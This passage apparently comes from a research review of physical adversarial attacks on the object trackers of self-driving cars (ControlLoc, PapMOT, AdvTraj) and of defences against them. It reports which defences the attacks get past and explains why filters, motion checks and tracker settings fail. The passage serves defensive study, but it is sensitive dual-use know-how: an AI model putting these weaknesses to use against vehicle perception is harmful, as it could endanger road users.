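| ControlLoc (2025) | Monitor | Pulls a multi-object tracker's track off a car | 79% of 360 videos |
| AdvTraj (2025) | Movement | Passes an identity number to another person or car | Up to 45% with people on foot |

Long and colleagues describe PapMOT as the first work to explore physical attacks on multi-object tracking. Nothing in the table contradicts this, but the claim can't be extended to single-object tracking, where Dela Cruz and colleagues trace physical attacks to a printed texture by Wiyatno and Xu in 2019.

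Ma and colleagues claim that ControlLoc is the first effective physical hijack of a driving system's whole perception pipeline, both detector and tracker. PapMOT does not conflict with that claim, because Long and colleagues used driving scenes only in their digital tests and left physical attacks on driving to future work. The word "effective" distinguishes ControlLoc from Jia and colleagues' earlier patch, which failed on the road.

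Wang and colleagues' claim is the hardest to pin down because its wording varies. Their abstract calls AdvTraj the first online and physical attack to manipulate identity numbers, where "online" means that the attacker can choose each movement as the scene unfolds. PapMOT's printed patch had already changed identity numbers in front of a real camera, so this broad claim depends on the word "online". Elsewhere they claim only that AdvTraj is the first online and physical attack to transfer an identity number to a chosen target. This narrower claim is easier to defend because PapMOT's patch was not designed to give the wearer's number to a particular person.

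## Defences and what they cost

Ma and colleagues tested their own attack, ControlLoc, against several published defences, and most of them failed. Because the attack's developers ran these tests, the defenders' own results matter too. Several of the defences were also designed for a different kind of attack, in which patches change an object's label.

| Defence | What it does | Result against ControlLoc |
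|---|---|---|
| Image filters | Remove fine detail from each frame | Median blur helped partly, at a cost in accuracy |
| PercepGuard | Checks whether an object moves as its class should | 98.8% of attacks got through |
| VOGUES | Checks that each tracked box contains a matching body or vehicle | 95% false alarms on video with no attack |
| PhySense | Reasons over appearance, behaviour and interactions | 89.2% of attacks got through |
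| Lidar added, camera leads | Combines two sensors | 76.8% of simulated runs ended in a collision or needless stop |
| Lidar added, lidar leads | Combines two sensors | Often corrected the error (no rate given) |

### Cleaning the image

The simplest defence is to filter each frame before it reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues tried five filters with Apollo's detector and tracker: JPEG compression, rounding colours to fewer levels, adding random noise, median blur, and non-local means, which averages parts of the image that look alike. They single out median blur, which partly blocked the attack when its window was large but also made the detector less accurate.

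A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a square window around it. A window 3 pixels wide removes a single odd pixel but hardly changes a block of colour 16 pixels wide. Erasing such a block from a plain background takes a window about 23 pixels wide, because the block must fill less than half of the window. A window that size would also erase a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide.

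Rounding colours has a similar weakness. With 8 levels instead of 256, each level covers 32 values, so adding 8 to every pixel leaves about three quarters of them at the same level. A patch that runs from black to white still spans all eight levels. Filters like these work better against faint digital noise than against patches, and they don't stop an attacker who only walks in a particular way.

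Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee against a defined set of attacks. Ma and colleagues did not test any, because they considered them too slow for driving and knew of none that covered both the detector and the tracker. Another approach adds noise designed to cancel the attacker's. Muller, Man and colleagues warn in *VOGUES* (2024) that this noise can pull a track off its object when there is no attack.

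### Checking movement against class

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which predicts an object's class from the positions and shapes of its boxes. It does this with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. For example, a patch might make the detector label the car ahead as a person, but the car's box stays wide and near the centre of the image while the vehicle behind it drives at speed. The network needs about five frames to predict a class.

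In the designers' own tests, PercepGuard caught over 99% of patches that relabelled a car as a person, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the attacker knew about the defence and also distorted the boxes, the detection rate fell to 86% for the largest patch. In a simulator, where the network also received the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object, the detection rate was 99%. On real roads and in a car park, where a monitor or projector displayed the patterns, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

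PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits its label. A hijack doesn't change the label, and a car whose track slides into the next lane still moves like a car. PercepGuard flagged 1.2% of ControlLoc's attacks, a lower rate than its false alarms on ordinary objects. Man and colleagues expected that it might catch hijacking because a static patch would struggle to produce consistent false movement, but ControlLoc's pattern is not static.

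Other researchers found the same weakness. Muller and Man, who had helped design PercepGuard, reported with colleagues in 2024 that it caught none of the hijacks that moved a vehicle's track 200 pixels sideways. PercepGuard also flagged one version of *FlyTrap* (2025), a physical attack on systems that follow a single target, only 2.8% of the time.

PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare, even if they are the kind it was built to detect. If one object in 10,000 were under attack and PercepGuard caught 99% of attacks, it would raise about 500 false alarms for every attack it caught. Man and colleagues therefore recommend using an alarm to warn the car's planning software, not to make it ignore the object.

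One test of PercepGuard comes close to a phantom identity. A monitor on the back of a truck showed pictures of people, and the detector recognised a person in 63% of trials. PercepGuard detected the attack in 83% of those trials. It missed two cases in which both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. A false box on a patch worn by a pedestrian would always move at a plausible speed, so PercepGuard would have to rely on the box's shape and position, and PapMOT's false box is designed to resemble the wearer's box in both.

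### Comparing the body with the track

VOGUES looks for the parts of an object as well as the object itself. One network finds key points, such as a person's head and limbs or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers. VOGUES draws a box around each set of points and tries to pair every tracked box with exactly one set, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. It raises an alert if the numbers of boxes and sets differ or if any box has no partner. Another network checks that the parts move naturally over time, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake the parts too.

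This check addresses hijacking directly, because the real car's wheels and bumpers stay where they are when its track moves away. In the earlier hijacking example, the track is 43 pixels from the car by frame 3 and their IoU is 0.40. If the key points gave an accurate box, VOGUES would raise an alert two frames before the real box returned.

Muller and colleagues report that VOGUES caught 99.5% to 100% of digital attacks and 46 of 49 physical hijacks, which they carried out with a projector. The overall false-alarm rate was 3.29%, which is hard to reconcile with the separate rates of 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance, since an average can't be higher than both.

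These results are for a single-object tracker. When Ma and colleagues applied VOGUES to multi-object tracking, it raised false alarms on an average of 95% of ordinary video across several score thresholds. They attribute this to frequent errors in matching poses to tracks.

More objects make false alarms more likely, since a single failed match triggers an alert. If each object independently had a 3.29% chance of a false alarm, ten objects would produce at least one 28% of the time. It would take about 90 objects to reach 95%, so the matching itself probably also gets worse when people and cars hide one another.

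Muller and colleagues suggest responding in stages. A single alert could make a car drive more cautiously, and consecutive alerts could hand control to a person. This approach would help with brief errors but not with a mismatch that persists because someone is partly hidden. Ma and colleagues still consider this kind of check promising if designers can reduce its false alarms.

VOGUES might work better against PapMOT than its designers' description implies. Muller and colleagues say that it cannot detect attacks that create objects, because a projected figure can look real even to a person. But PapMOT's pattern is not a picture of a person. Under its published rule, VOGUES would raise an alert if the detector drew two boxes around someone and the pose network found only one body, because the counts would differ. This assumes that the patch doesn't also fool the pose network.

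### Reasoning about the whole scene

PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), labels each object using its estimated position, speed and size in three dimensions, its texture, its behaviour (such as turning right) and its interactions with other objects (such as one car following another). It links the objects in a graph and chooses the set of labels that best fits all the evidence, so it can correct a wrong label as well as detect it.

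Yu and colleagues report that PhySense detects wrong labels with over 99% accuracy and corrects them with 98% accuracy. They also tested it during 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, where it did slightly worse because objects hid one another. Running it changed the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average.

ControlLoc got past PhySense in 89.2% of cases. Ma and colleagues explain that the patch hardly changes the car's attributes and that the false movement remains plausible. PhySense, like PercepGuard, checks for wrong labels, which the attack does not produce.

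### Checking consistency over time

Ma and colleagues also dismiss two defences from 2024, VisionGuard and PhyScout, that check for inconsistencies between frames. They argue that these systems would have nothing to detect because a hijacked track moves smoothly, but they did not test either one. The argument is plausible for the track's path, but ControlLoc also makes a car's box jump sideways, disappear for a few frames and return away from the track. A defence that examined the detector's boxes might detect this.

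A language model might also detect such a jump. In a case study in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a model received seven frames of data in which an attack moved the box of the car ahead into the left lane, and it identified the inconsistency. This is one example, and a shift into another lane may be easier to detect than one that leaves the box overlapping the car.

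Newer work continues in this direction, though some of it doesn't involve patches. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) presents STTrust, a defence for vehicles that share what their sensors detect. STTrust gathers evidence across frames and vehicles, keeps a measure of trust for each identity, and looks for objects that suddenly appear, jump or vanish. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests the comparison of class and motion on disguised uncrewed boats.

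Checking for people who appear suddenly might help against phantom identities. People usually enter a camera's view at the edge or from behind something, whereas a phantom created by a patch starts in the open, on top of someone the tracker already follows. However, a person stepping out from behind a friend looks much the same, so the check would also produce false alarms in crowds.

### Adding lidar

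Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a pattern on a screen does not change its measurements. Whether adding lidar helps depends on how the car combines it with the camera. It made almost no difference when the camera was Apollo's main sensor. ControlLoc still caused a collision or needless stop in 76.8% of simulated runs, compared with 77.5% in the main simulator test. When lidar was the main sensor, it could often correct the camera's error.

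Some systems merge the two sensors' data earlier, inside the neural network. Ma and colleagues cite research in which attacks on the camera alone still seriously degraded these systems. They also point out that Tesla and other companies rely mainly on cameras, so this defence would require new hardware.

An attacker can create a phantom object in lidar data by injecting false points that look like a car. *ADoPT* (2023) checks whether each cluster of points is consistent with clusters in earlier frames, and finds fake objects in 97.2% of cases. Checking consistency over time therefore works against lidar phantoms, but a printed patch creates its phantom in the camera image, which has no such points to check.

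### Changing the waiting times

Reducing R means the tracker deletes hijacked tracks sooner, but it also deletes the tracks of hidden people sooner. The table quantifies this trade-off, assuming 30 frames per second and a person half a metre wide who walks behind an obstacle at 1.4 metres per second.

| R | Longest life of a ghost track | Distance covered by a car at 50 km/h in that time | Widest obstacle a person can pass without losing their number |
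|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 0.17 s | 2.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30 frames | 1 s | 14 m | 1.9 m |
| 60 frames | 2 s | 28 m | 3.3 m |

With R at 5, walking behind a pillar is enough to split a person's track in two. A surveillance operator would probably find that unacceptable. It might be acceptable in a self-driving car, where it helps avoid braking for objects that aren't there, but the car also needs to keep tracking a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van.

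A lower H restores lost tracks sooner but lets in more phantoms. The next table gives the average time until a box has appeared in H consecutive frames, assuming frames are independent.

| Box | H = 2 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random false box, present in 10% of frames | 3.7 s | 10 hours |
| False box from a patch, present in 90% of frames | 0.08 s | 0.29 s |
| Real person, detected in 90% of frames | 0.08 s | 0.29 s |

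Raising H almost eliminates random phantoms but delays the patch's phantom by only a fifth of a second, because the tracker can't distinguish a steady false box from a real person by counting frames. With H at 30, the patch would need 7.5 seconds on average to produce a phantom, longer than a walker usually stays within PapMOT's range, but a real person's track would take just as long to start.

Ma and colleagues propose handling unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by giving each track a confidence score, instead of changing R for every track. A car could then brake less hard for a track that has had no matching detection for half a second. But the track of a child hidden behind a van would also have a low score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such errors in ordinary conditions remain unsolved.

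### Filter settings and appearance

StrongSORT adjusts its Kalman filter to the detector's confidence, so a low-confidence box moves the track less than a high-confidence one. Ma and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason StrongSORT resisted ControlLoc better than ByteTrack and BoT-SORT. The evidence is weak, since four of 160 attacks failed on StrongSORT, compared with two on BoT-SORT and one on ByteTrack. Successful attacks also needed fewer frames on StrongSORT than on any other tracker.

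The adjustment could help an attacker. StrongSORT multiplies the filter's noise setting by one minus the confidence score. Suppose a false box is 50 pixels from a track and the filter would normally move the track 25 pixels towards it. At a confidence of 0.6 the adjusted filter moves it 36 pixels, and at 0.9 it moves it 45. ControlLoc is designed to raise the false box's confidence, so the filter would follow that box more closely. The adjustment is better suited to half-hidden people, whose boxes tend to have low scores.

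This may be part of why StrongSORT did well against AdvTraj in scenes where people often block one another from view. Wang and colleagues credit the adaptive filter and a method that smooths a track across short gaps. Such smoothing normally needs frames from after the gap, so it would be of little use to a car that has to react immediately. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of either feature from that of StrongSORT's appearance matching.

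Wang and colleagues' real-world driving tests provide better evidence for appearance matching. The table shows transfer rates when people walked in front of a stopped car, either across its view or along its direction of travel.

| Tracker | Crossing, similar clothes | Crossing, different clothes | Along, similar clothes | Along, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT (no appearance matching) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 30% | 25% |
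| BoT-SORT | 37.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 0% |
| StrongSORT | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

BoT-SORT did considerably better when the simulated people wore different clothes, but SORT hardly improved. When the people looked identical, the three trackers with appearance matching did worse than ByteTrack in both driving scenes. Appearance matching would therefore offer little protection among people in uniform.

Relying too heavily on appearance is also risky. Real attackers succeeded 50% to 75% of the time against DeepSORT, which matches mainly by appearance. Wang and colleagues recommend careful rules for updating the stored appearance. Such rules would also matter against BankTweak's misleading entries.

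### Defending against movement

To counter AdvTraj's sudden changes of speed, Wang and colleagues suggest more flexible motion models, such as a particle filter, which keeps many possible positions for each person instead of one. Some of those positions could allow for a sudden stop. But no model can predict for certain that someone will stop, and a tracker that keeps more positions has more chances to match the wrong person in a crowd.

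Another proposed defence is to measure depth with lidar or several cameras. Two people whose boxes overlap in the image may be a metre apart in depth, and that difference would help the tracker keep them separate. Depth would help less if the attacker walked beside the target at the same distance from the camera.

Another defence is to train the motion model on adversarial paths. Wang and colleagues expect this to make ordinary tracking worse, because trackers are tuned to the way people usually move. They warn that it could cause frequent identity switches when nobody is attacking, and leave measuring that trade-off to future work.
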